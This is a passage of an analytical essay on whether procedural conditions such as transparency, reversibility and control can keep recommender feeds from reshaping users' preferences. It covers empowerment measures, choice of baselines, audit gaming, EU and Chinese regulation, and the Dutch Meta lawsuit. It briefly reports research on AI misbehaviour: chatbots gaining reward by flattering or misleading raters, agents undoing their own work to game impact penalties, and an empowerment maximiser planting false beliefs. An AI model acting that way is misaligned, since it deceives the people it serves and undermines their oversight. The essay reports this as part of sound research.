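Both faults are easy to repair, and Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch. They report no experiment and leave open how to measure distance, how large the tolerances should be and which baseline to use. In the example, raising the maximum gap from 1.5 to 2 would let both feeds pass. Even with these choices settled, the design would still need its estimate of well-being to choose between feeds that stay within the limits.

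### Keeping options open

Empowerment, the preservation of a person's future options, is the nearest thing to a procedural ranking target. A system that maximised it would not need to know what someone wants, because it would try to keep every option open to her. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for machines that assist people whose goals are hard to guess, and tested it with people on a simulated remote-control task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers a more scalable version, which learns from experience how strongly a person's actions affect what happens later.

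The usual measure of empowerment is channel capacity, the most information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If a viewer has eight buttons and each reliably brings up a different programme, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the buttons do nothing, it is zero.

Empowerment would make a poor target for a feed. A slider with 1,024 positions that each put the same ten posts in a different order would give users 10 bits of empowerment but almost nothing they wanted. The measure could also become trivial, because if a working search box already lets users reach every item, the order of the feed hardly affects their score. Like reachability, empowerment ignores whether anyone would take the necessary steps.

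Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise channel capacity for similar reasons. It favours giving people as many options as possible and ignores their mistakes. They propose a measure based on how likely a person is to achieve each goal she might have:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)²

The chance is lower for goals that take longer. Squaring it gives more weight to reliability. A viewer who can always get either of two topics by asking has log₂ (2 × 1²), or 1 bit. A viewer who can ask for any of four topics but gets the right one only half the time has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

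This measure also discourages very long menus. Suppose a viewer is 20 times as likely to pick the film she wants as any particular other film on the menu. Her power under Heitzig and Potham's formula is greatest with 19 films, at about 2.4 bits. With 100 films it falls to about 1.5 bits, because she picks the wrong film too often.

But the formula doesn't determine which 19 films to show. It counts every possible goal equally, so 19 films about coin collecting could score as well as 19 on different subjects if the designer listed each film as a separate goal. The designer therefore largely decides the ranking by writing the list of goals. A designer could give more weight to the goals a person is more likely to have, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for future work, but the system would then need an estimate of the person's preferences, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

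Maximising empowerment can also conflict with the other conditions. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate and so achieve more of their goals. Increasing one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI assistant can have this effect on bystanders near the person it helps. On a platform, a tool that helped one seller reach more customers could push another seller's listings out of sight.

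The measure might also fail to detect what happened to the reader of angry posts. If she can still bring up calm posts with one tap, her external options haven't changed, even though she no longer wants to see those posts. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and would count her ability to develop other beliefs and preferences as part of her options, but they don't say how.

Empowerment is more promising as a limit than as a target. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible requirement that people's power never fall, but warn that sometimes no action may satisfy it. A feed could pursue some other target as long as it didn't make people less able to get what they asked for.

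### Compared with what?

Most of these methods measure influence against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a reader values an angry post at 5.5 after a year on a personalised feed during an election.

| Baseline | Her value for an angry post under it | Measured effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 4 | +1.5 |
| Chronological posts from accounts she follows | 5 | +0.5 |
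| Random posts from the whole platform | 6.5 | −1 |

The feed left her tastes angrier than they were at the start, but less angry than random posts would have. Carroll and colleagues call changes under random recommendations natural because nobody has selected the posts, but if most posts on a platform are angry, a random feed will mostly show angry posts.

A bad baseline can also give the system new incentives to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent in a sushi restaurant. If its penalty grows as things move away from the starting state, it gains by taking a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Similarly, a video service penalized for any departure from a child's starting tastes would have an incentive to keep him watching cartoons after he had begun to outgrow them.

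If the penalty instead compares the present with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent can gain by undoing its own work. In another example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continues while the vase is intact, and the agent gains by putting it back on the belt. Similarly, a service with this baseline could earn its reward by teaching someone French, then reduce its penalty by getting her to forget it.

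Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, while including the action's delayed effects. The penalty then applies once to each change, and undoing the change doesn't reduce it. This works well for a penalty, but as a limit on a feed it could let small changes accumulate. A limit of 0.2 points a week would allow a steady push of 0.1 points a week, which adds up to 5.2 points in a year.

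Another option is to base the comparison on what the user has agreed to see. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes comparing a platform's feed with either a chronological feed or a random selection of posts from sources the user has chosen. An auditor generates both feeds for a series of hypothetical users and applies a statistical test to each pair. The platform passes if the test never finds a significant difference. The two feeds don't have to contain the same posts, so many rankings can pass, and the platform can choose among them.

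The result depends heavily on how many posts the auditor examines. Suppose she records only whether each post is angry, and accepts a 5 percent risk of failing a compliant feed. Under Cen and colleagues' formula, a feed with 6 angry posts out of 10 passes against a baseline with 4, but a feed with 60 out of 100 fails against a baseline with 40. A pass on a short feed may therefore mean only that the auditor had too little evidence to detect a difference.

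Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user follows conspiracy theorists, her baseline will include their posts. A platform's algorithm can also lead users to follow new accounts, as it did in the experiment on X. A chronological baseline would include posts from those accounts, and the comparison would count them as the user's own choice. A baseline limited to accounts she followed before the algorithm suggested any would be better, but it would become less relevant every year.

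An auditor interested in one kind of influence may not need a complete baseline feed. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) considers rules that require a filter to behave similarly for specified pairs of inputs. For Graff's Alice, such a rule could require Sharely to show her similar advertisements whether or not her recent activity suggested insecurity. This would protect her from one form of targeting without specifying what else her feed should contain.

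No baseline is neutral, and the right one depends on the purpose. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, because a comparison with no teaching would count every successful lesson as excess influence. They also point out that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. A regulator could require companies to report results against two or three baselines, so that a company couldn't report only the one that made its feed look harmless.

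### Passing the test without meeting the condition

Once a company must pass a test, its engineers have a reason to improve the test result, even in ways that may not benefit users. A platform that has to offer explanations can add a vague one to every post. If auditors check a reset button by looking at the next 30 videos, the company could ignore the user's old records when choosing those 30 and use them again afterwards. Under the bounded-influence limit, it could move every user 1.4 points from the baseline and keep them there.

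A company can also improve its result by choosing a model that favours it. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" when a system is rewarded according to the same model of human behaviour that it relies on. Carroll and colleagues' learned model unintentionally made the unpenalised recommender look much better than it was. A company that estimated its own influence would have little reason to correct an error in its favour.

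As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose maximising their measure only "softly", so that the system chooses high-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. They expect that any measure of power will leave out something important, and that a system that optimises the measure too strongly may damage whatever is left out. They also call for independent experts to look for ways the whole approach could go wrong.

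For a feed, it matters who runs the test and how much the company knows about it. Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run their audit on itself and be sure it will pass for a given set of hypothetical users. This helps an honest company comply, but it would also let a dishonest one treat those users differently from everyone else. Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing the requirements and keeping the test cases secret. The company would know that the "not interested" button has to work and how often, but not which accounts will press it or what they will reject.

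## What happened when laws required transparency and control?

Several of the tests described so far need powers that outside researchers lack, such as access to a company's records or the authority to order a change. The European Union has given some of these powers to regulators and auditors. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to explain how they rank items and to offer feeds without profiling. Chinese rules on the same subject took effect in March 2022.

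### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must list the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. The platform in the earlier example, which counted a comment ten times as much as a click, could probably comply by writing, "We rank posts mainly by how likely you are to interact with them, because people find such posts relevant." It would not have to publish the weights, explain why a particular post came first, or report how the feed changes its readers. Critics cited in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) doubt that a few vague sentences in the terms of service would educate or empower anyone. Regulators can find out more than users, because Article 40 lets them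 demand an explanation of a recommender's design, logic and testing.

Articles 27(3) and 38 cover control. If a platform offers several ways of ranking items, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them at any time, directly and easily, from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, an option that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the Article 38 duty extends to personalised advertisements.

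Article 38 lets platforms choose the default and decide what the alternative shows. A chronological feed would qualify, and presumably so would a list of the country's most popular videos, even if few users wanted to watch them.

Article 25 of the DSA forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring responsiveness to reasons. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that designers may still nudge users towards choices they might have missed, as long as they don't breach this rule. But Article 25 restricts the interface, which Kanwal and Tran's model separates from the recommendation, so it could apply to a misleading button but probably not to a ranking that favours angry posts. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's main consumer and data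 protection laws.

| Provision | Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1) and (2): disclose the main parameters | Transparency | Exact weights, reasons for single recommendations, effects on the user |
| Article 27(3): let users choose between ranking options | Control | Any duty to have more than one option |
| Article 38: offer an option without profiling | Control | The default, and whether the alternative is any good |
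| Article 25: no deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Transparency and responsiveness to reasons | The choice and order of items |

### A choice that did not last

Facebook and Instagram offered Europeans a feed without profiling, but users had to keep choosing it. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both apps. The organisation complained that the option was hard to find and that the apps returned to the profiled feed in every new session and when users moved between sections (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). People who chose the feed without profiling also lost functions, including direct access to their messages, according to Bits of Freedom (2025). The organisation used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands was holding a parliamentary election on 29 October.

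The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta had broken Articles 27(3) and 38. It reasoned that users who choose a feed without profiling do so deliberately and don't deliberately undo that choice by moving to another section of the app, so an app that then reverts to the profiled feed overrides their choice. The court found that making people choose repeatedly did not fit the wording of Article 27(3), caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, contrary to Article 25. It also connected control over a feed with the freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections.

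The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persist when users changed sections or closed the app, and to make the option easy to reach where it was hard to find. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that any order should apply only until the election, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri infers from this that the company did not intend to comply. That goes further than the evidence, since lawyers often make incompatible arguments in case one succeeds. But the six-to-twelve-month estimate does look exaggerated, because Meta told the appeal court that it had made the changes by 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

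They still came too late for the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year. Its main judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

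Bits of Freedom also objected that Instagram marked the way to the other feed only with a small "v" beside the words "For You". The judges rejected this objection because they thought users could recognise the "v" as the usual symbol for a drop-down menu. They did not consider the functions that users lost by switching, because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on that complaint. The order therefore makes a user's choice of feed last, but it does not address whether a platform may make that feed less useful.

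The case is not over. Meta stopped disputing the breach in this appeal but told the court that it would contest the finding in full proceedings. It also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom reported in May 2026, and that appeal was still pending when Fabbri published his account at the end of July. The Supreme Court will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only Dutch users (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*), and the European Commission has not issued its own interpretation of Article 27(3).

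### What the official auditors found

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors had checked the same duty in quite different ways.

| Platform | How the auditors checked users' control over ranking | What they concluded |
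|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | Inspected the service for a way to choose and change options | It was available and "directly and easily accessible" |
| TikTok | Tried to establish whether the options altered the recommendations throughout the period | They could not obtain enough evidence |

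The finding on Facebook and Instagram is the opposite of the Dutch court's 2025 finding on several parts of both apps. Meta may have changed the apps in the meantime, or the auditors may have looked at different screens. But the check that Solarova and colleagues quote covers only whether users could select and change an option, so it would have missed a choice that disappeared when the user closed the app.

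Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions in the reports where its auditors admitted that they could not assess something, while other platforms got positive ones for claims with little supporting evidence. YouTube's auditors, for example, did not report how much the options changed the recommendations. Such audits give platforms a reason to prefer auditors who are less candid about what they don't know. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors may come to depend on the companies they audit.

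None of these checks could show that a feed described as free of profiling really was. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users, and a simple one could check compliance with Article 38. An auditor could train one account on cooking videos and another on betting videos, have both follow the same accounts, and then switch both to the feed without profiling. If that feed really uses no profiling, the two accounts' feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts with identical histories. The auditor would need to test many pairs, because feeds also vary at random.

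A single inspection also goes out of date quickly. TikTok once attached explanations to its videos, but they had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper. A platform can remove such explanations and still comply with Article 27, which requires only a general description in the terms and conditions.

### How many people choose the other feed?

No public figure seems to exist for how many Europeans use the feeds that Article 38 requires. Fabbri describes an August 2025 call for tenders in which the Commission sought outside help to learn, among other things, how often users switch to them. The closest figure comes from the experiment on X, where 24 percent of American participants were already using the chronological feed. That figure isn't a good estimate for Instagram, whose users had to choose again in every session.

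The Dutch ruling allows a useful comparison because it made users' choice of feed persist in the Netherlands but not in neighbouring countries. Suppose feeds without profiling accounted for 2 percent of viewing in both the Netherlands and Belgium in December 2025, and by June for 9 percent in the Netherlands and 3 percent in Belgium. The new design would account for about 6 points of the 7-point Dutch increase, provided nothing else had affected the two countries differently. Publicity around the lawsuit might have done so.

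Meta may have even better data, because it kept about 4 percent of users on the old design until mid-March 2026 while it looked for technical faults. If it chose those users at random, comparing them with the rest would show how much the old design had discouraged people from using the alternative. A regulator could ask for the results. A small difference would suggest that few people wanted the alternative in the form Meta offered it, though the missing functions could also have discouraged them.

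### Switching off and deleting tags in China

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must tell users prominently that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must also offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop providing them immediately.

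The Chinese rules differ most from the DSA on user tags, the labels a service gives people to personalise what they see. Users must be able to select or delete these tags, so the father who played nursery songs could delete "parent of a toddler" and keep "jazz". The DSA has no equivalent, so a European would have to rely on general data protection law to correct or erase such a label. On paper, China's rules therefore do more to make the system state reversible.

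The effect of deleting a tag depends on what else the recommender uses. If the ranking model still has the father's full listening history, it can keep recommending nursery songs without the tag. Researchers could test this with copied accounts, as they could test a reset button. There is little public evidence on how well the tag controls work or how many people in China switch recommendations off.

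China's rules also go well beyond procedure by forbidding algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending and requiring providers to promote "mainstream values". Users may be able to remove a company's assumptions about their interests, but they have no similar control over what the government requires the company to promote.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It lists recommendations among the things an AI system may produce, so it can apply to feeds. To show that a feed breaks the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to establish four things:

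1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In the invented trial, autoplay raised the share of viewers who watched a 75-minute episode at 11 p.m. from 30 to 70 percent. This meets the third requirement, because at least 40 in every 100 viewers watched an episode they would otherwise have skipped. The second requirement is arguable, because autoplay made people far less sensitive to the episode's length, but the screen showed the length clearly throughout. The first is doubtful, since the countdown is visible and the company can say it is there for convenience. Klenk's definition of manipulation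 might cover autoplay, but a court need not adopt that definition.

One late night would not meet the fourth requirement. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, so months of lost sleep might count, though an authority would have to link them to autoplay. Under the preamble, common and lawful commercial practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An ordinary feed probably falls below these thresholds, while a service that deceived problem gamblers into betting when they were most vulnerable would be much more likely to meet them.

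Another reason the ban probably wouldn't cover the feed of angry posts is that the Act prohibits impairing people's ability to make informed decisions, and a change in taste doesn't necessarily impair that ability. By the tenth week, the reader may understand how the feed works and choose angry posts because she now likes them.

### Addictive design

The DSA's rules on risk have so far led the Commission closer to the problem of autoplay than the AI Act has. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being, and to reduce them. The Commission has announced three preliminary findings under the DSA that concern the design of feeds:

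- In February 2026 it found that TikTok had not done enough about features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission described users going into "autopilot mode" and judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and meritless, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*.
- In July it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram. It said that Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make recommendations less engagement-driven, as Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*, reports.
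- In November it objected to TikTok's "rabbit hole effect", in which watching videos about, for instance, sadness or body image brings more of the same, as described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

The companies can contest these findings before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of global annual turnover. The proposed changes would alter the default, so they would also reach users who never open a settings menu.

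To establish a risk, the Commission needs evidence about how feeds affect people, and the platforms' reports contain little of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that both the risk assessments and the audits noticeably lacked specific metrics and data. ECNL (2026), a civil society organisation, made much the same complaint about the risk reports.

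Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued in May that the DSA's scope and enforcement were too weak to prevent harm from manipulative and addictive design, and called for an ambitious new consumer law. On 11 November the Commission proposed one, the Digital Fairness Act. It would also cover streaming services, many of which fall outside the DSA's rules for platforms because they choose their own catalogues. According to the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, adults would gain the right to switch off autoplay, endless content, notifications unrelated to their activity, and rewards such as daily streaks. The right would apply where a company intends its design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably foresee that effect.

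Under the proposal, authorities would not have to prove that a breach was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. This would make enforcement much easier, because an inspector could check for a working off switch without running an experiment on viewers. But the proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", so companies could still dispute whether they had to provide the switch. National Law Review suggests that a company's own records may settle the dispute, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase viewing time could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

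The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal, and some MEPs want it to go further. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects that an off switch puts the responsibility on users when the design undermines their choice. Her Social Democratic group wants personalised recommendations off by default and addictive features limited to users who explicitly consent. Her objection is strong for autoplay at one in the morning, because the viewer least able to stop watching is also unlikely to look for a setting. It is weaker for personalised recommendations in general, because many people find them useful and a feed without them can bury a sister's pregnancy announcement under 80 newer posts.

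### Duties that are still missing

Inspectors can now check whether a notice exists, whether a user's choice of feed persists, and whether users can easily reach that choice. They can check less reliably whether the notice is true or whether profiling has stopped, but the law gives them grounds to ask. None of these laws gives users a specific right to undo a feed's effects on their habits, their tastes or the list of accounts they follow.

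The list of accounts a user follows is the easiest of these to regulate. Someone in Europe could exercise her rights under Article 38 and still see posts from accounts that the algorithm had led her to follow, as happened in the experiment on X. A law could require platforms to let users unfollow all such accounts at once, and an inspector could test this in minutes. A law requiring platforms to restore users' earlier tastes would be unworkable because no platform could guarantee the result.

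Legislators have mostly relied on criteria that are easier to prove than responsiveness to reasons. The Digital Fairness Act would regulate particular features, and the Commission's cases rely on risks to health and well-being. Both could cover autoplay, but neither clearly covers Graff's example of Alice, who sees an advertisement for concert tickets when she is feeling insecure. The ad involves no endless scrolling, and an evening at a concert may do her no harm. Article 25 and the AI Act refer more directly to people's ability to make informed decisions, but neither specifies how to measure it. The Commission could start by asking platforms to include randomised tests, such as the autoplay trial, in their risk assessments.

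## Do the conditions escape the endogeneity problem?

An inspector doesn't need to know users' preferences to check whether a feed without profiling stays switched on. This is the main reason to hope that the four conditions avoid the endogeneity problem. The angry feed raised its satisfaction score from 4 to 8 by changing the reader, but a platform can't repair a broken switch by changing the reader. The hope is justified for requirements that concern only the platform, but those that concern the user's understanding, wishes or approval are open to much the same objection as a satisfaction score.

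### Checks that ignore what users want

We can test whether a standard has the problem by changing only the user's values and seeing whether the result changes. If it does, a platform can improve its result by changing the user. A satisfaction score fails this test, as the angry feed's rise from 4 to 8 shows.

The statement "a comment counts ten times as much as a click" is true or false whatever the reader thinks of angry posts. A calm post can be reachable even if the reader would never take the steps that would bring it into her feed. If a switch to an alternative feed stays on after the app is closed, it does so whether the user loves or hates that feed. Auditors can test all of this with automated accounts.

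Someone still has to decide which facts a platform must disclose and which items users must be able to reach, and the people who decide have probably spent years on feeds themselves. But they can decide before a particular feed runs and apply the same rule to everyone. Then the feed's effect on its users can't lower the standard the feed has to meet.

### The switch in week ten

Suppose the platform with the angry feed meets every requirement of this kind. In week ten, it shows the reader a plain notice explaining how it ranks posts and how the feed has changed its readers. The notice lets her switch to a calm feed with one tap, and the change lasts. She reads and understands the notice, and keeps the angry feed.

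This is no surprise, since she now values a calm post at 3 and an angry one at 8. But two different people could make the same choice. One has discovered that she cares about politics, and would stand by her taste for angry argument however long she thought about it. The other likes angry posts only out of habit, after seeing them for ten weeks.

Suppose an observer at first thinks the reader is equally likely to be either kind of person. If 95 percent of both kinds would keep the feed, the observer learns nothing from her decision to keep it. If 95 percent of the first kind but only 60 percent of people with the induced taste would keep it, her decision raises the probability that she is the first kind to about 61 percent. The more thoroughly a feed changes people, the closer the two percentages become and the less anyone can learn from their choices.

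The result also depends on when the platform makes the offer. If the reader's values change evenly over the ten weeks, they look like this:

| Week | Value of a calm post | Value of an angry post | Feed she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Calm |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | Calm |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Angry |
| 10 | 3.0 | 8.0 | Angry |

She would use the same switch to move to the calm feed in week three but not in week four. A company that wanted to offer a choice without losing readers could wait a month before offering it. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to offer the choice in the first week. That would have kept this reader on the calm feed, but it might also have kept the listener on her pop songs when she could have come to love string quartets.

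The choice in week ten is some evidence that the reader isn't like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to stop and can't. A working switch protects people who want to leave, and the screen-time experiment suggests there are many of them. The switch does much less for people whom the feed has changed so that they no longer want to leave.

### Where each condition depends on the user

Each of the four conditions has a part that concerns only the platform and a part that concerns the user.

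| Condition | What depends on the platform | What depends on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The explanation is accurate and easy to find | She cares enough to read it, and she understands it |
| Reversibility | The system clears its records and lists the accounts it led her to follow | She wants to go back, and her tastes change when she tries |
| Responsiveness to reasons | The relevant facts are on the screen, and nothing plays until she chooses it | She counts those facts as reasons and acts on them |
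| Control | Her settings work, last, and let her reach other items | She wants something different, and she endorses what she gets |

The angry feed with its new switch can satisfy everything in the middle column, so any complaint about what happened to the reader has to rest on the right-hand column, where the feed may have influenced the result.

The understanding condition doesn't fully escape the problem, even though a comprehension test has right answers that don't depend on anyone's tastes. One such test asks users to predict their next fifty videos, and a feed can make this easier by narrowing their interests. For example, someone who watches only angry videos can correctly predict fifty more. An auditor could reduce this problem by asking about actions the user seldom takes, such as pressing "show fewer".

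Reversibility has a similar weakness. Counting only people who want their old tastes back is fair to a French course, whose students are glad of what they learned, but it also lets a feed influence who gets counted. Suppose that after ten weeks on one feed, 50 of 100 users want their old tastes back, and with help 30 of them succeed. A second feed changes people more thoroughly, so that only 5 of 100 want their old tastes back, and 4 succeed. The second feed scores 80 percent and the first 60 percent, because the test leaves out the 95 people who don't mind how the second feed changed them. An auditor should publish both the number of users who want their old tastes back and the percentage of them who succeed, but still couldn't tell from these figures whether the 95 resemble the French students or the reader of angry posts.

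The autoplay experiment recruits viewers who say beforehand that an episode's length matters to them late at night. If a service had taught most of its viewers not to care about sleep, it would find few people to recruit and could truthfully report that autoplay overrides hardly anybody's reasons.

### Which moment's values should count?

An auditor may not be able to solve these problems by choosing the right moment to ask users what they want. Carroll and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, compared eight rules for scoring a system's actions when a person's values can change. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the designer knows every set of values the person could come to hold and how the system's actions would change them. Even so, they found that each rule either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system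 too cautious.

| Values used to score each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at that step | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| Those she holds at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Those she held at the start | Can lock her into old values or push her into a life she will hate |
| Those she would have held without the system | Rules out improvements that only the system could bring, and can still reward unwanted influence |
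| Those she holds at that step, provided the system leaves her values to develop as they would have without it | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Those she holds now, with no regard for later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
| Every set she could hold, with the system at least as good as doing nothing by each | Often permits only doing nothing |

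A satisfaction survey in week ten resembles the rule that uses final values. Under that rule, the system gains by converting Bob even if it acts only once, because the converted Bob also judges the step that converted him. Carroll and colleagues see something similar in the usual training of chatbots, where people compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot can gain by flattering or misleading its rater.

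Judging influence by a user's starting values isn't safe either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will dislike the life. By his starting values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes, because this standard gives no weight to what he wants later.

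The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. The system may choose any of these policies unless another of them is better by at least one set of values and no worse by any.

Suppose the reader's values could only be her starting ones (6 for calm posts and 4 for angry ones) or her later ones (3 and 8). The result then depends on how she would rate a week without the app.

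| Her rating of a week without the app, by either set of values | What the cautious rule permits |
|---|---|
| 0 | A calm feed, an angry feed or any mixture |
| 5 | Only a feed with 50 to 60 percent calm posts |
| 6 | No feed at all |

If her rating is 0, the rule permits everything, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two feeds. If it is 6, the calm feed fails by her later values, and any feed with angry posts fails by her starting values. Carroll and colleagues expect that in many settings inaction will be the only policy that passes. They suggest this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran conclude that caution becomes trivial unless someone also says how to evaluate changes in preferences.

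This doesn't prove that a procedural standard must fail. The eight rules evaluate actions by the values a person holds or could hold, and can represent her wishes about the influence itself only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest also using the person's values to score the change from one set of values to another, which would bring their model closer to the four conditions. But the model would still have to specify which moment's values to use for that score.

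Kanwal and Tran's endorsement test has this problem because it uses the person's final preferences. Suppose an auditor measures the reader's dissatisfaction with her feed by how much higher she would score the other one. In week three she would score the calm feed about 0.4 higher, so the angry feed would fail a strict test. From week four she prefers the angry feed, so it passes. A feed that changed her faster would pass sooner. The calm feed would also pass, since it leaves her preferring calm posts, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

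Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their result depends on when the evaluation takes place, and mention judging over a longer window instead. If an auditor averaged the reader's dissatisfaction over the first ten weeks, the average would be about 0.37. Over twenty weeks, it would be half that if her values stayed the same. The longer the window, the more the weeks in which she is content with the change would outweigh the weeks in which she would have objected.

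Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that recommenders should instead learn people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. They suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user should ask for her consent before showing it, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers. They expect these higher-level preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, so the reader might still wish in week six that she didn't enjoy angry posts. But they concede that a recommender could change the higher-level preferences first and then get her consent to the rest. Their proposal would therefore make manipulation harder but would not remove the endogeneity problem.

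### More options, whatever people come to want

Economists have had a similar dispute about markets. Since people's choices are often inconsistent and depend on how someone presents the options, many economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden rejects this approach. He proposes an opportunity criterion, which *Taking psychology seriously* summarises as the view that everyone has an interest in having more opportunity, whether or not their choices are consistent.

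Sugden compares this with choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 75 you will want a world cruise, money for your children or a large bequest for stray dogs, but you can see that a larger pension is to your advantage. Similarly, a new user could want both feeds and a lasting switch between them without knowing what she will like in ten weeks. The middle column of the table of conditions is mostly opportunities like these.

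Sugden also gives reason to doubt the difference between the two readers in week ten. He denies that people have an inner rational self whose real preferences an economist could uncover by removing errors. He thinks people's choices depend on context, and so do their thoughts about what matters in life. If so, there may be no answer for an auditor to find about whether the reader "really" endorses her taste.

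But the pension comparison is weaker for a feed, because a pension provider doesn't normally influence what its customers will want at 75. Suppose it sent them a magazine for forty years that taught them to want only its own cruises. A customer could reasonably object to the magazine at 30, even if her pension would be just as large and she would be delighted with the cruise. The opportunity criterion alone gives her no grounds for that objection.

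*The limits of opportunity-only* (Dold and Rizzo, 2021) argues that Sugden's criterion neglects how preferences form and whether people have agency. It draws on the economist James Buchanan, who thought people wanted to change themselves and so direct their own lives. A person with this aim may prefer fewer options if having more makes her choices depend more on how someone else arranges them. The people who put binding limits on their own phones had something like this preference. Sugden's defenders could answer that the tool for setting limits was itself an additional option.

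Part of the disagreement is about whether people care how their tastes change. In an interview that Dold and Rizzo quote, Sugden says he has never wanted to change himself and suspects that most people haven't either. If he is right, few users will care how a feed formed their tastes, and giving them options may be enough. People with what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences would care. Nobody seems to have measured how many recommender users are of each kind.

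Dold and Rizzo's alternative does not escape the endogeneity problem either. They define agency as a person's own sense of agency, and acknowledge that this sidesteps "happy slave" cases, in which someone feels in charge even though oppression or manipulation has formed her preferences. They accept this because they take welfare to be subjective. By their definition, the reader in week ten has agency if she feels that she does, but the experiments with fake sliders show that this feeling may prove little.

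### Judging the capacity instead of the choice

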